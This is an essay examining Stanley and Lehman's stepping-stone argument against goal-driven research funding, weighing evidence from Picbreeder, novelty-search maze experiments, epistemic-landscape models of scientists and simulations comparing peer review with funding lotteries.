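# The stepping-stone argument against objective-driven research funding and planning

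## What the argument claims

The stepping-stone argument is a criticism of how public agencies, universities and companies choose which research to pay for. It starts from the idea that an ambitious goal is a poor guide to how to reach it, because the discoveries that lead there seldom look like the goal. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, computer scientists who work on artificial intelligence, set out the argument for general readers in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They had come to the idea through Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, and through experiments with simulated robots in mazes. Much of the book applies the idea to other areas, including careers, schooling and, in a chapter called "Unchaining Innovation", the funding of science. In a March 2015 radio interview, Stanley cited grant funding as an example of a culture built on metrics.

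### Objectives, stepping stones and the vacuum tube

In this argument, an objective is a goal that someone fixes in advance and then uses to decide which step to take or fund next. An engineer who would like to see a computing machine some day, but picks each project for other reasons, does not have an objective in this sense.

A stepping stone is a discovery that makes a further discovery reachable, whether or not anyone foresaw the connection. Stanley and Lehman's standard example is the vacuum tube, a device that channels electric current through a vacuum. According to *Review Essay*, a 2026 blog review of the book, more than 18,000 of them went into ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer. Yet the tube was first used in radio receivers, where it turned very fast alternating current into a direct current that could register as a signal. In 1900, nobody listing the problems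 to solve before a computer could be built would have included radio reception.

Stanley turned the example into a thought experiment when he spoke to the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy on the podcast *Infinite Loops* in October 2025. He imagined brilliant scientists working on vacuum tubes around 1850 who are told to drop this dull device and build something far more interesting, a computer. He said they would produce neither a computer nor a vacuum tube.

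This trap is called deception, though the term implies no intent to mislead. A situation is deceptive when steps that look closer to the goal lead away from it, or when steps that look like a retreat lead towards it. Suppose a planner gives every position *x* a score *f*(*x*), an estimate of how near *x* is to the goal, and takes a step only if it raises the score. If every route to the goal includes at least one step at which *f* falls, the planner never arrives. The planner escapes if somebody finds a better *f*, or if the rule allows some steps that lower the score. Much of the disagreement over the argument is about how often real research offers one of these ways out.

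Stanley and Lehman propose replacing the objective with interestingness, their word for an expert's informed judgement that something is worth pursuing without a stated end. Unlike an objective, interestingness changes over time. An idea that was interesting last year may be routine now that others have followed it up, so a search guided by interest has no fixed point to converge on.

The vacuum tube is weaker evidence for the argument than it may seem, because the engineers who developed it for radio had the objective of detecting radio signals. They weren't trying to build a computer, yet they produced a necessary part of one. A funder could conclude from this that it should back many different goals at once, but the example doesn't support backing work with no goal.

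### The premises

Put as a chain, the case against goal-driven funding has five links.

1. An ambitious goal lies many steps away, and most of the steps are out of sight at the start. This is close to a definition, since Stanley and Lehman call a problem ambitious when its solution is more than one stepping stone away. The empirical question is whether a given goal fits the description, and the Moon landing, the Human Genome Project and the American war on cancer are the obvious places to ask it.

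2. The steps don't resemble the goal. This is an empirical claim about how often something happens, and a bold one. Stanley and Lehman offer it as a hypothesis: almost nobody who invented a prerequisite of a major invention had that invention in mind. Picbreeder, which kept the full ancestry of every picture, tests it in an artificial setting, and the large goal-directed programmes test it in a real one.

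3. Anyone who selects steps by measured progress towards the goal will therefore reject some steps that the goal needs. The inference holds only if the measure rewards resemblance to the goal and the selector throws away whatever scores low. The robot mazes test it under controlled conditions. Citation counts, benchmark scores and automated research agents (AI systems that run experiments and choose the next from the results) test it nearer to working science.

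4. Grant review selects by stated goals, predicted impact and agreement among reviewers. This is a claim about institutions, and the studies of how panels treat novel proposals bear on it directly.

5. Grant review therefore rejects steps that ambitious goals need. Even with everything above it granted, this can fail on the facts, because a rejected idea may find money elsewhere or may have deserved its rejection. The best evidence comes from funders that have tried something else, such as long grants to people, lotteries, or support for proposals that divide reviewers. Models of scientists choosing their own topics help to show when a whole community loses by selecting too narrowly. Alignment research, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, is a live case: a field with a declared goal and no agreed route to it.

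Stanley bases his description of grant review mostly on his own years as an applicant. He told O'Shaughnessy that agencies such as the US National Science Foundation want to know the deliverables and the impact beforehand, so he could not tell them his most interesting ideas. If he is right, much of the damage happens before any panel meets, because applicants hold back whatever they can't forecast, and a study of rejected proposals would miss it. But in Lux Capital's *The future of science in an age of spending cuts* (2025), he also repeated a joke to Samuel Arbesman, the venture capital firm's scientist-in-residence, that academics propose what they think the panel wants and later do what they wanted anyway. To the extent that the joke is true, the stated goal is partly a formality and constrains research less than the argument implies.

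The objection to rewarding agreement among reviewers needs its own argument, since a panel can agree on a project that has no objective. Stanley told Arbesman that experts agree about what a field already knows and start to disagree at its edge, so a rule that rewards agreement favours proposals from well inside the edge. Applicants, on his account, learn this and stop submitting proposals from the edge. In the book, he and Lehman add that people with opposed tastes who must agree on one choice often settle on a compromise that none of them finds interesting. Neither point depends on objectives being deceptive, so a reader could believe that panels average away the best ideas while rejecting everything about mazes and false compasses, or the reverse.

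The argument also applies less well to ordinary grants than Stanley and Lehman tend to admit. They object to ambitious objectives, and they say that a goal one step away is a good guide. But applicants for ordinary grants usually promise modest results that take a few years' work along a visible path. The stronger complaint about most grants is that the agency shuts out projects whose results nobody can forecast, because it asks every applicant to forecast a result. That may be a serious loss even if the goals of the funded projects mislead no one.

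Stanley and Lehman object to applying a single measure to everyone. They don't mind if individuals in a system have their own goals, because those goals differ and the system as a whole still has no unified objective. They say this in a passage quoted in reading notes on the book by FoAM, an arts and science network. On this account, their objection applies much less to an agency that funds thousands of unrelated projects, each with its own target, than to one that ranks them all by their contribution to one national priority.

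### The strong version and the modest version

The book and the talks that followed it make two claims, one much stronger than the other. The stronger claim is that pursuing an ambitious objective directly usually prevents people from achieving it. Stanley and Lehman write in the book that "the greatest achievements become less likely when they are made objectives", and they conclude that the truest path to such achievements is to have no objective at all. The more modest claim is that some resources should go to work that has no stated objective. In the book's discussion of science funding, they write that "some of our resources should support the interesting over the objective", and they say they are not proposing to fund only the proposals that split reviewers.

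In the strong version of the argument, Stanley and Lehman claim that a search without objectives produces valuable discoveries nobody planned, but not that it will reach a goal chosen in advance. They report that their own alternative, an algorithm called novelty search that looks only for behaviour unlike what it has already seen, also fails in the hardest mazes, and they conclude that no method reliably reaches a chosen distant target. Stanley told O'Shaughnessy that anyone who hears "the best way to solve your problem is novelty search" has missed his point. Unplanned finds may be enough for a funder with a general interest in discovery. A charity that exists to cure one disease gets a warning about its current method but no alternative to it.

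It is also unclear what would refute the strong version. The Moon landing looks like a counterexample, but *Review Essay* defends the argument by saying that much of the American space programme, for all its unknowns, broke down into engineering problems. It would not have done so in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon. That is a fair distinction, but if every objective that succeeds is judged afterwards to have been modest, no success could count against the claim. To test it, somebody has to judge how many unknown steps remain, and do so before the outcome is known.

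In recent interviews Stanley has mostly defended the modest version of the argument. In The Knowledge Project's *Kenneth Stanley*, he agreed with the host that objectives are good when they are modest and get complicated when they are ambitious. He told O'Shaughnessy that a ban on objectives would be "a perversion of the point" and that he is content for some grants to fund safe work with predictable results, as long as some money goes to work whose outcome nobody knows. With Arbesman he distinguished objectives from constraints, which limit the area of research without setting a goal within it. An AI laboratory can refuse to fund finger painting, unless someone makes a case that it bears on AI, and still let its researchers follow their interests within the field. He called the view that anything goes a straw man.

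His present workplace uses a similar mixture. In 2025 Stanley joined Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI-run laboratories, and hired Lehman for a team on open-endedness, meaning search that keeps producing interesting discoveries indefinitely. In the company's own profile of the team, *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), Lehman describes "a portfolio of risk" in which some projects are highly ambitious and others more likely to succeed. A colleague, David D'Ambrosio, says that a grounded goal helps focus the research, because algorithms that do well on toy problems often rely on assumptions that fail in a real laboratory. The profile shows that people who hold the theory make room for goals, but since it comes from their employer, it is no evidence that the arrangement works.

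Stanley doesn't say how large the undirected share should be. In *How to Nurture Scientific Discoveries Despite Their Unpredictable Nature*, the astrophysicist Abraham Loeb (2012) had already suggested, without calculating the figure, that agencies give a small fraction of their funds, "say 20%", to open research in centres of excellence, with no programme of goals attached. Loeb argued from the history of physics and had no search algorithm, so the modest version of the argument doesn't need one. Without some figure, the modest version is almost too easy to accept, since any agency that runs one small scheme for unplanned work could claim to satisfy it. The dispute is over whether the next million should go to undirected work or to the best remaining project with a plan.

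### The charge of randomness

People new to the argument often object that it amounts to acting at random. Most possible experiments lead nowhere, and a goal at least rules out many of them. Without a goal, they argue, public money would fund experiments chosen by chance.

Stanley replies that choosing something because it is interesting draws on everything the chooser has learned. He also claims that such a choice uses more information than one guided by a distant objective. Researchers know little about the circumstances in which somebody will reach a distant goal or the steps that will lead there, but an expert with decades of experience knows a lot about the past and which ideas opened up others. He agrees with his critics that random search works poorly. He told Arbesman that search with no constraints at all is random search, which is "not a good algorithm for doing anything".

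He offers some loose evidence, pointing out that most people on lists of lucky discoveries have strong records, which shouldn't help if the discoveries were only luck. This is suggestive, but people with strong records also have more money and make more attempts, and their accidents are recorded more often, so the lists would look much the same even if expert hunches were worth little.

The word "random" is therefore wrong, but the reply doesn't settle the harder question of how good the hunches are. An expert's sense of what is interesting comes from the same training that produces the field's conventional opinions, and it can follow fashion. If one expert's judgement is a reliable guide, the shared judgement of several ought to be a better one, yet Stanley distrusts agreement. He can hold both positions if experts mainly share knowledge of the familiar and the valuable part of each one's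 taste is not shared. That is possible, and data on reviewers' scores could support or contradict it.

Accountability is another difficulty. Loeb notes that funding agencies have to justify their use of taxpayers' money over a period of years. Ministers can't audit spending that is based on a hunch. Stanley suggests that applicants explain why their question is interesting instead of promising a result. He compares this to settlers heading west across North America, who couldn't have said what they would find but had reasons to expect more from the west than from the polar north. Reviewers could weigh such reasons, but they would find it harder to tell at the end of the grant whether the money had been well spent.

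### Older defences of undirected science

The practical advice is much older than the book. Vannevar Bush, who directed American research during the Second World War, argued in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945) that the government should pay for basic research and let scientists choose their subjects, since practical advances draw on a stock of knowledge that nobody collected with those uses in mind. In "The Republic of Science" (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, compared scientists to people working on a jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each watching for the next piece that the others' moves have made it possible to place. He argued that a central authority directing them all would reduce their joint progress to what one person could manage. Polanyi's planner fails for lack of knowledge, but Stanley and Lehman use a mechanism from search to show how a planner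 can fail even while measuring progress accurately, because the step nearer the goal can be a dead end. They also disagree with Polanyi about consensus, since he trusted the shared opinion of scientists to decide which work deserved support. Their mechanism is easier to test than a stock of knowledge or a jigsaw, because a programmer can build it, run it with and without an objective, and count how often each version reaches the end of the maze.

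## Picture breeding and robot mazes: the experiments behind the argument

Lehman and Stanley ran that comparison with simulated robots in mazes, taking the goal out of the search program and leaving the rest unchanged. Picbreeder, the picture-breeding website, came first, and its records show how people came across pictures they hadn't set out to find.

### Breeding pictures

Stanley and his colleagues at the University of Central Florida opened Picbreeder to the public in August 2007. A visitor saw fifteen pictures, clicked on the ones she liked and pressed a button marked "Evolve". The program combined and mutated her choices to make fifteen new pictures, and she chose again. When she reached a picture worth keeping, she published it on the site. Other visitors could then start from her picture instead of a random one, which the designers called branching. Her original stayed on the site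 for anyone to use.

Each picture was the output of a small network of mathematical functions, such as sine waves and bell curves. For each point, the program gave the network the coordinates and the distance from the centre, and the network returned a brightness. A mutation could change the strength of a connection or add a new function, so pictures could become more intricate over generations. Random networks almost always produce meaningless patterns, yet users bred recognisable faces, butterflies, planets and a skull.

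Much of this depended on branching. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 7,500 published pictures by August 2010, 88% of which began as branches of other pictures. An average session lasted about 20 generations, roughly when users of earlier picture-breeding programs got tired. But the average published picture had 151 generations behind it, because each user continued from where an earlier session had stopped.

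### The alien face and the car

Stanley's favourite example is his own. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, a set of lecture slides from 2014, Stanley says he branched from an alien face that somebody else had published, because he wanted more alien faces. As he kept choosing pictures, the eyes moved down and turned into wheels, and he had a car. He concludes that he could find the car only by not looking for it. Someone who wanted a car would never have picked the alien face, because it doesn't look like a car.

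Stanley did have a goal. He was trying to breed more alien faces, much as the radio engineers who developed the vacuum tube were trying to improve radio. He found the car because he was willing to drop his goal when something better turned up, and because another user with different tastes had already made the alien. The story is good evidence for opportunism and for keeping other people's odd results available, but weaker evidence for working with no goal.

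Besides the car, Stanley shows similar pairs for a teapot, a penguin, a lamp and several other pictures, and claims that the stepping stones "almost never" resemble the final product. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, make the slightly weaker claim that most complex pictures had close ancestors that looked like something else. They illustrate it with three pairs and give no count, although the site's records would have allowed one. There are exceptions, such as a lineage of eight faces printed by Secretan and colleagues. Each step looks more like a face than the one before, so a user with a face in mind could have followed it.

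The site's ratings allow a more systematic test, though they measure popularity rather than resemblance. Most top-rated pictures did not have top-rated parents, so a site that kept only its most popular pictures would have lost the ancestors of most of its later successes. Still, top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, against 0.09 for pictures in general, which suggests that popularity was a useful guide to which pictures to build on. But the site displayed popular pictures on its front page, and about four times as many users branched from them. This roughly matches the difference in top-rated children, so the extra attention alone could explain it.

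### Turning discoveries into targets

If the images that lead to a picture seldom look like it, a program that selects for likeness should have trouble finding it. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this by setting six pictures from Picbreeder as targets. They used the same evolutionary algorithm and kind of network that had produced the pictures, so a failure could not be explained by the software being unable to draw them.

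The main change was that a formula, not users, chose the pictures. It compared each candidate with the target at every point of a 128-by-128 grid, using brightness and the change in brightness between neighbouring points. Woolley and Stanley also let the program search far more pictures than the users had, with a population of 150 instead of 15 and up to 30,000 generations. They ran it 20 times on each target.

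| Target | Generations to the original | Successful runs out of 20 | Mean generations in successful runs | Connections in the original | Mean connections in the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

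Even the successful copies needed much larger networks than the originals. Woolley and Stanley's explanation is that a mutation that corrects one corner of the picture raises its likeness score, so the program accumulates small corrections and never finds the simple underlying pattern. They also respond to the objection that their formula measured likeness poorly. For about the first seven generations, the ancestors of the original Eye looked nothing like an eye, so a more accurate formula would have been even more likely to reject them.

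That explanation is convincing, but the experiment has no comparison group. Woolley and Stanley chose their targets after people had found them, and people had found the Skull only once. Twenty undirected runs would almost certainly have missed it too, and Woolley and Stanley say that breeding it again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. The count of 74 generations covers only the line that led to the Skull, not everything other users tried on the site. So the experiment shows that likeness is a bad guide to the Skull, but not that ignoring the Skull is a better way to get it. Woolley and Stanley reply that reaching the same target repeatedly is the wrong test, and that the right one is whether a method keeps producing interesting pictures of some kind, but passing that test doesn't help a funder who needs a particular result.

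Later work has also narrowed the result. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) briefly reviews attempts to reproduce Picbreeder images. It reports that adding quality diversity helps. This is a family of methods that collects many different kinds of candidate while keeping good examples of each. It also reports that gradient descent works well on a network whose structure is fixed beforehand. Gradient descent still aims at the target, but it calculates how to adjust all the connections to reduce the error instead of trying random mutations and keeping the winners. If a different search method can reach the same pictures, then the failures in 2011 came from combining a target-based score with blind mutation, not from the target alone.

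### Searching for novelty

Picbreeder had no objective-driven version for comparison, and people made all the selections. For a cleaner comparison, Lehman and Stanley wrote novelty search, an algorithm that needs neither a goal nor a person to pick the winners. They introduced it in 2008, and *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the full account.

Before the search starts, the experimenter decides what counts as a robot's behaviour. In the mazes it is simply the place where the robot ends up. The program then runs each robot and compares its behaviour with the current population and with an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time. The robot's score is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

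ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

Here *x* is the new robot's behaviour, μ₁ is the most similar behaviour on record, μ₂ the next most similar and so on, and dist is the chosen measure of difference. The experimenter sets *k* by trial. A high score means that few robots have ended up nearby. High scorers become the parents of the next generation, and any robot whose score passes a threshold goes into the archive permanently. As robots fill one part of the maze, the scores there fall, and the archive discourages the search from returning. The program stops when a robot reaches the goal, but the goal does not affect which robots reproduce.

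Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search takes much less computation than trying every possible network, because vast numbers of different networks drive the robot to the same spot and therefore count as one behaviour. The networks also start small and grow, so simple behaviours tend to come first. In their example, a two-legged robot at first only falls over. Novelty search rewards it for falling in a new way, but eventually the new ways of falling run out, and the robot has to stay upright to do anything different.

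### The mazes and the walking robot

In the maze experiments, a small neural network steered a robot that could sense nearby walls and the general direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of choosing parents and kept the other settings the same. The first rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, measured in a straight line, the second rewarded novelty, and the third assigned random scores. They ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 trials per run.

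The medium maze has dead ends that lead close to the goal. Objective-based search and novelty search both solved it in every run, but novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, compared with 56,334 for objective-based search. Random scoring succeeded in 21 runs. In the hard maze, the robot must first move into areas much further from the goal. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs, taking 35,109 trials on average when it succeeded. Objective-based search succeeded in 3 runs and random scoring in 4.

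In the hard maze, a sensible-looking measure of progress worked no better than random scoring. But Lehman and Stanley designed that maze to be deceptive, so the score of 39 to 3 shows how much damage deception can do, but not how common it is.

Lehman and Stanley chose walking as a harder and more familiar problem. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to get as far as it could. The objective version rewarded distance from the start, while novelty search rewarded new behaviour, measured by the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for the objective, and its best robot managed 13.7 metres against 6.8. Unlike in the maze, nobody had built the dead ends by hand. However, they deliberately left out the aids that engineers usually add to this problem, such as forcing the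 legs to move symmetrically, so the search began with less knowledge of walking than engineers would normally give it.

Lehman and Stanley also tested the methods on 360 randomly generated mazes, this time using evolved computer programs to steer the robot. Novelty search again solved more mazes than objective-based or random selection did. This is better evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one particular maze, although maze navigation is still unusually well suited to an algorithm that rewards reaching new places.

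### Where novelty search breaks down

Among the same random mazes, novelty search was less effective on the harder ones. When the shortest route to the goal was longer than about 80 steps, few mazes were reliably solved by any of the methods.

Novelty search also has difficulty with open space. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could earn high novelty scores by wandering off in slightly different directions outside it. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Objective-based search did no better, solving it in 2. The walls had partly served the purpose of a goal, because they made it hard for robots to reach new places without learning to navigate.

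The results also depend on a person's choice of what counts as different. The robot's end position suits a maze, because the goal is a position. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in opposite corners could look identical, and novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. The measure can be imprecise, but it must separate the behaviours that lead to progress. A grid that recognised only 16 places made the search about three times slower, and recording 200 points along the robot's route made little difference. Research has no obvious equivalent of the end position, and two projects that look alike to an administrator may differ in an important way.

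Several people have tried combining novelty search with an objective. Jean-Baptiste Mouret did so in 2009, when he repeated the maze experiment using both kinds of score. By Lehman and Stanley's account, novelty alone reached a solution fastest, but the combination found more exact ones. They suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution and then an objective to refine it. This fits the modest version of the argument quite well.

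Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, acknowledge that novelty search gets lost in especially large spaces. They are wary of mixing novelty with an objective in one score, because a misleading objective can still misdirect the search. They instead added a human user, who watched the robots' behaviour, picked promising ones, and could ask for ordinary offspring, a short burst of novelty search or a short burst of goal-scored optimisation. This found solutions three to four times faster than novelty search alone in the same mazes. The best-performing method in this comparison therefore included human judgement, novelty search and the option of using an objective.

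### From algorithms to institutions

The most serious difficulty in applying these experiments to government science funding is that researchers can plan a detour. The maze program selected robots by their straight-line distance from the goal, with no information about the walls in between. Anyone with a floor plan would measure the distance along the corridors, and the dead ends would no longer look promising. Lehman and Stanley illustrate deception with a woven finger trap, which tightens when the victim pulls and loosens when he pushes his fingers together. But a person who understands the trap pushes because he wants his fingers out, so he keeps the objective and gives up only a crude measure of progress towards it.

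They answer that nobody can work out the stepping stones to an ambitious goal beforehand. That is plausible for computing in 1850, when nobody had a map. It is much less plausible where scientists have a good theory of the problem and can explain why an apparently backward step is necessary. The experiments leave out this middle ground, where people have a partial map and revise it as they go, and where most funded research probably takes place.

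Trials in science also cost far more than simulated ones. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials to solve the hard maze, and an agency that makes 3,000 grants a year would take nearly twelve years to fund that many projects. Nobody would accept a portfolio in which almost every project was funded only because it differed from earlier ones. This is a reason to use existing knowledge to avoid hopeless trials, and Stanley would agree, since his criterion of interestingness relies on expert knowledge. It isn't a reason to favor objectives as such, because objective-driven search usually failed in the hard maze even with 250,000 trials and needed more trials than novelty search in the medium maze. But novelty search doesn't use expert knowledge, so its success isn't evidence for the value of expert hunches.

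Funders also have many goals, whereas the maze program applied a single score to every robot. A national research system supports cancer biology, astronomy and bridge engineering at the same time, so a project that looks useless for one purpose may score well for another. Lehman and Stanley largely exempt such a system from their criticism. The nearest equivalent among algorithms is a search with several objectives. In *Abandoning Objectives* they note that this kind of search may escape some traps, because progress can continue on one score when it stalls on another, but that it isn't immune to deception. They didn't run such a search in these mazes, nor did they simulate researchers competing with one another in their choice of topics, as models of scientific communities do.

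Picbreeder also relied on people's judgement. Users recognised a face or a butterfly because they had spent their lives looking at things, and some were much better at it than others. According to Secretan and colleagues, the ten users who published most, about 2% of those registered, produced over half of the top-rated pictures. Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site with AI models that can interpret images in place of people. A single model with no goal tended to publish dozens of near-copies of the same few shapes, such as foxes and fishbones. Giving the model 1,000 different personalities made the collection far more varied, and it matched the human collection on some measures, though the human one still led on most. Between 10% and 20% of the pictures in such AI collections were noisy patterns that may have inflated the scores.

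This is encouraging for Stanley in one respect, because variety among the choosers seems to matter as much as their freedom from a goal. It also shows how Picbreeder differs from a grant panel. A Picbreeder user judged a finished picture at a glance, without spending money, and could go back if the next generation disappointed her. A panel judges a proposal for work that nobody has done. Someone who is excellent at recognising an interesting result may be poor at predicting which project will produce one.

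Stanley's reply that he isn't selling the algorithm goes back to *Abandoning Objectives*, where Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective. They say that the results expose a fault in objectives, and that a search can use many other kinds of information. On this reading, novelty search can expose the fault without fixing it. Its failures in the open maze therefore do little harm to the argument, since searching for the objective failed there too.

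The reply answers the complaint that novelty search is a weak problem-solver. It doesn't address the objections about institutions, which concern whether the fault appears when searchers have theories, several goals and the ability to change their measure of progress. The paper also gives advice, ending with the line "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." The experiments support the narrower claim that dropping the score can help when a search is stuck with one misleading score and has no map, and that such a score may look reasonable to the person who chose it.

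## Models of scientists choosing what to study

Scientists, unlike the robots in the mazes, choose their own topics and watch what others find. A rule that traps one searcher might therefore do little harm to a community whose members start in different places. In an early mathematical model, published in 1990 by the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher, scientists who want credit spread out over rival projects because a crowded project offers each of them less. Later models gave the scientists a map to explore.

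### Topics on a map

Modellers represent a subject as a map called an epistemic landscape. Each location is one approach to studying the subject, and its height is the scientific value of what a researcher would learn there. Similar approaches lie close together. The simulated scientists start in different places, know only some of the nearby locations, and move by a fixed rule.

Suppose six topics in a row have values 1, 3, 2, 1, 4 and 9. One funder starts with the first topic and pays for a neighbouring one only if its value is higher. She moves from 1 to 3 and stops, because the next topic is worth only 2. Another funder starts at the same topic but pays for any neighbour that nobody has studied. He moves through 3, 2, 1 and 4 and reaches the 9.

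He succeeds only because there is a 9 at the end of the row. If the last two topics had been worth 1 each, he would have paid for four more projects and found nothing better than the 3. He also never has to choose a direction, because in a row he has only one unvisited neighbour at a time.

Real research topics can branch in many directions. If twenty yes-or-no choices define a project, such as whether to use a certain instrument or accept a certain theory, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible projects, each with twenty neighbours that differ from it in one choice. At 3,000 grants a year, an agency would need almost 350 years to try every project once. A funder can't cover that many projects by selecting for novelty alone, so she needs some way to decide which unexplored neighbours to skip. Novelty search avoided this problem in the mazes by counting many different networks as one behaviour,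 but a funder could do the same only if she already knew which differences between projects don't matter.

### Followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, built the model that most later work has adapted or criticized. Their map is a 101 by 101 grid whose opposite edges connect. Two smooth hills rise from a flat plain of no value, and the scientists start at random places on the plain.

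The simulated scientists follow one of three rules. Controls ignore everyone else, keep going while the ground rises, and turn when it falls. Followers look at the eight surrounding locations and prefer the best one that somebody has already tried. Mavericks prefer surrounding locations that nobody has tried, but they also turn back when the ground falls.

Mavericks seemed to do far better than followers. Ten mavericks found both summits in 99% of runs, taking 80 rounds on average, while ten followers never found both. Four hundred mavericks explored 90% of the valuable ground within 200 rounds, while 400 followers explored only 17% in 1,000 rounds. When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks to the 400 followers, the share explored rose to 28%. They attributed part of the increase to stuck followers who got moving again by using the mavericks' trails, and they concluded that the best community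 has a few mavericks among many followers.

The model is less relevant to deception than it seems, because its hills are smooth and every uphill path leads to a summit, though perhaps the lower one. On the row of six topics, a maverick would try the 2, go back to the 3 and stay there. Weisberg and Muldoon tested whether scientists should spread out, not whether they should accept a loss of value on the way to something better, as Stanley and Lehman's argument requires.

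Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, then read the code and found that it didn't match the published rules for controls and followers. On the plain, controls stood still 98% of the time. The followers' code had "greater than or equal to" where the rule required "greater than", so a follower alone on the plain moved back and forth between two equally worthless places for the rest of the run.

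| Rule, with ten scientists | Original runs that found both summits | Original mean rounds | Corrected runs that found both summits | Corrected mean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

Mavericks also did worse in the corrected version than in the original, although Alexander and colleagues had reported no error in the mavericks' rule. With 200 scientists and 500 rounds, controls explored 89% of the valuable ground, mavericks 51% and followers 29%. Alexander and colleagues also counted each group's discoveries separately and found that mavericks did not help followers. A hundred followers explored 23% of the valuable ground on their own and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them.

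This counts against the idea that scientists should avoid whatever others have tried, since the controls ignored everyone else's work. But it doesn't show that scientists should crowd together. Alexander and colleagues also tested scientists who steer away from any colleague who comes too close. A population of 100 such scientists took 41 rounds on average to find both summits, compared with 42 for controls and 54 for mavericks. They had a small advantage because they sometimes guessed the way to the top when on a hill, but keeping their distance did them no harm.

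*Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reports that Weisberg and Muldoon's results could be reproduced in another programming language. It also reports that small changes to the scientists' rules can make an important difference, which is harder to deal with than bugs, which are easy to fix. The shape of the landscape matters too, and the two smooth hills in Weisberg and Muldoon's model are a guess.

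To see how much depends on that guess, Alexander and colleagues built landscapes from *N* yes-or-no choices, like the twenty above. The value of a project is

*f*(*b*) = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ, with *n* = *N*

where *b* is the list of choices and each term is the contribution of one choice. That contribution also depends on *K* other choices nearby in the list. With a large *K*, a change that helps one scientist may hurt another whose remaining choices are different. When the contributions were random, copying colleagues' successful changes made almost no difference to the value that scientists reached. When similar projects had similar values, copying was a great help. With 96 choices and *K* = 4, scientists who copied needed about 280 steps, and those who worked alone needed nearly 1,000. Nobody knows which kind of landscape a real field resembles, so these results can't tell a funder how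 far to encourage people to build on each other's successes.

### Explorers who need company

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, kept the two hills but changed the scientists. She pointed out that Weisberg and Muldoon's own figures favour a community made up entirely of mavericks. They had recommended a mixture because they thought maverick research probably costs more, but their model contains no costs. She thought the followers implausible because they often repeat other people's work exactly, even though a second visit to a location earns no credit in the model. She also rejected the assumption that scientists can see only adjacent locations. If a round lasts about two months, such scientists would know nothing of work they could be doing themselves within four months.

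In her version, explorers and extractors both go only to unvisited places. Explorers choose the one farthest from other people's work, and extractors choose the one closest to somebody else's best discovery. She then varied how far both types could see and move.

When explorers could see and move only one location at a time, they did best without extractors, at least early on. After 50 rounds, a group of 40 explorers had found 15% of the total value, compared with 8% for a group that was half extractors. At ranges of three or more locations, mixed groups did best and groups of explorers alone did worst. At a range of ten, explorers also made the outcome more predictable. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation was 12.5 percentage points for groups of extractors and 3.1 for groups with 40% explorers.

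Thoma's results fit well with the modest version of the stepping-stone argument, that some people should look far from existing work, provided that others read widely enough to notice and develop what they find. The results also suggest a problem with judging researchers individually. At a range of ten, the average extractor in a mixed group found more than four times as much value as the average explorer. A funder who renewed grants based on individual output would drop the explorers, and the whole group would do worse. Thoma suggests that prestige and special grants for novel work may keep real-life explorers going.

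### Peer review against a lottery

In the models described so far, scientists go wherever they like. *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (Avin, 2019) adds a funder who decides which of them can work. The landscape has one hill of random size for every 100 locations and one scientist for every 200. A grant lasts between two and seven years. When it ends, the scientist adds the value of that location to the community's total and applies for money to move to the best adjacent location. Newcomers at random locations also apply, and about one applicant in five succeeds. Avin simulated each funding rule five times, for 50 years each time, and compared the average totals.

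In Avin's model, a peer-review panel judges proposals by what earlier projects have revealed. It rejects anything more than about two steps from existing work and funds the most valuable of the remaining proposals. A second rule renews everyone's grant and admits no newcomers. A third, a lottery, gives every applicant the same chance. As a benchmark, Avin included an all-knowing funder who always picks the most valuable projects.

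The landscape also changes as scientists work on it. Once a project is completed, a scientist who repeats it gains nothing. In some runs, a major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and raises a new hill at a random location, so the discovery can be a stepping stone.

On large landscapes, the lottery accumulated much more value than peer review did, and with all the changes switched on, it did about as well as the all-knowing funder. In an earlier version, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, the lottery came slightly behind peer review on a map of 50 by 50 locations and far ahead on one of 500 by 500. The larger map also had fewer scientists per location, so size wasn't the only difference. Avin kept that ratio constant in the later version, and the lottery still won on large maps.

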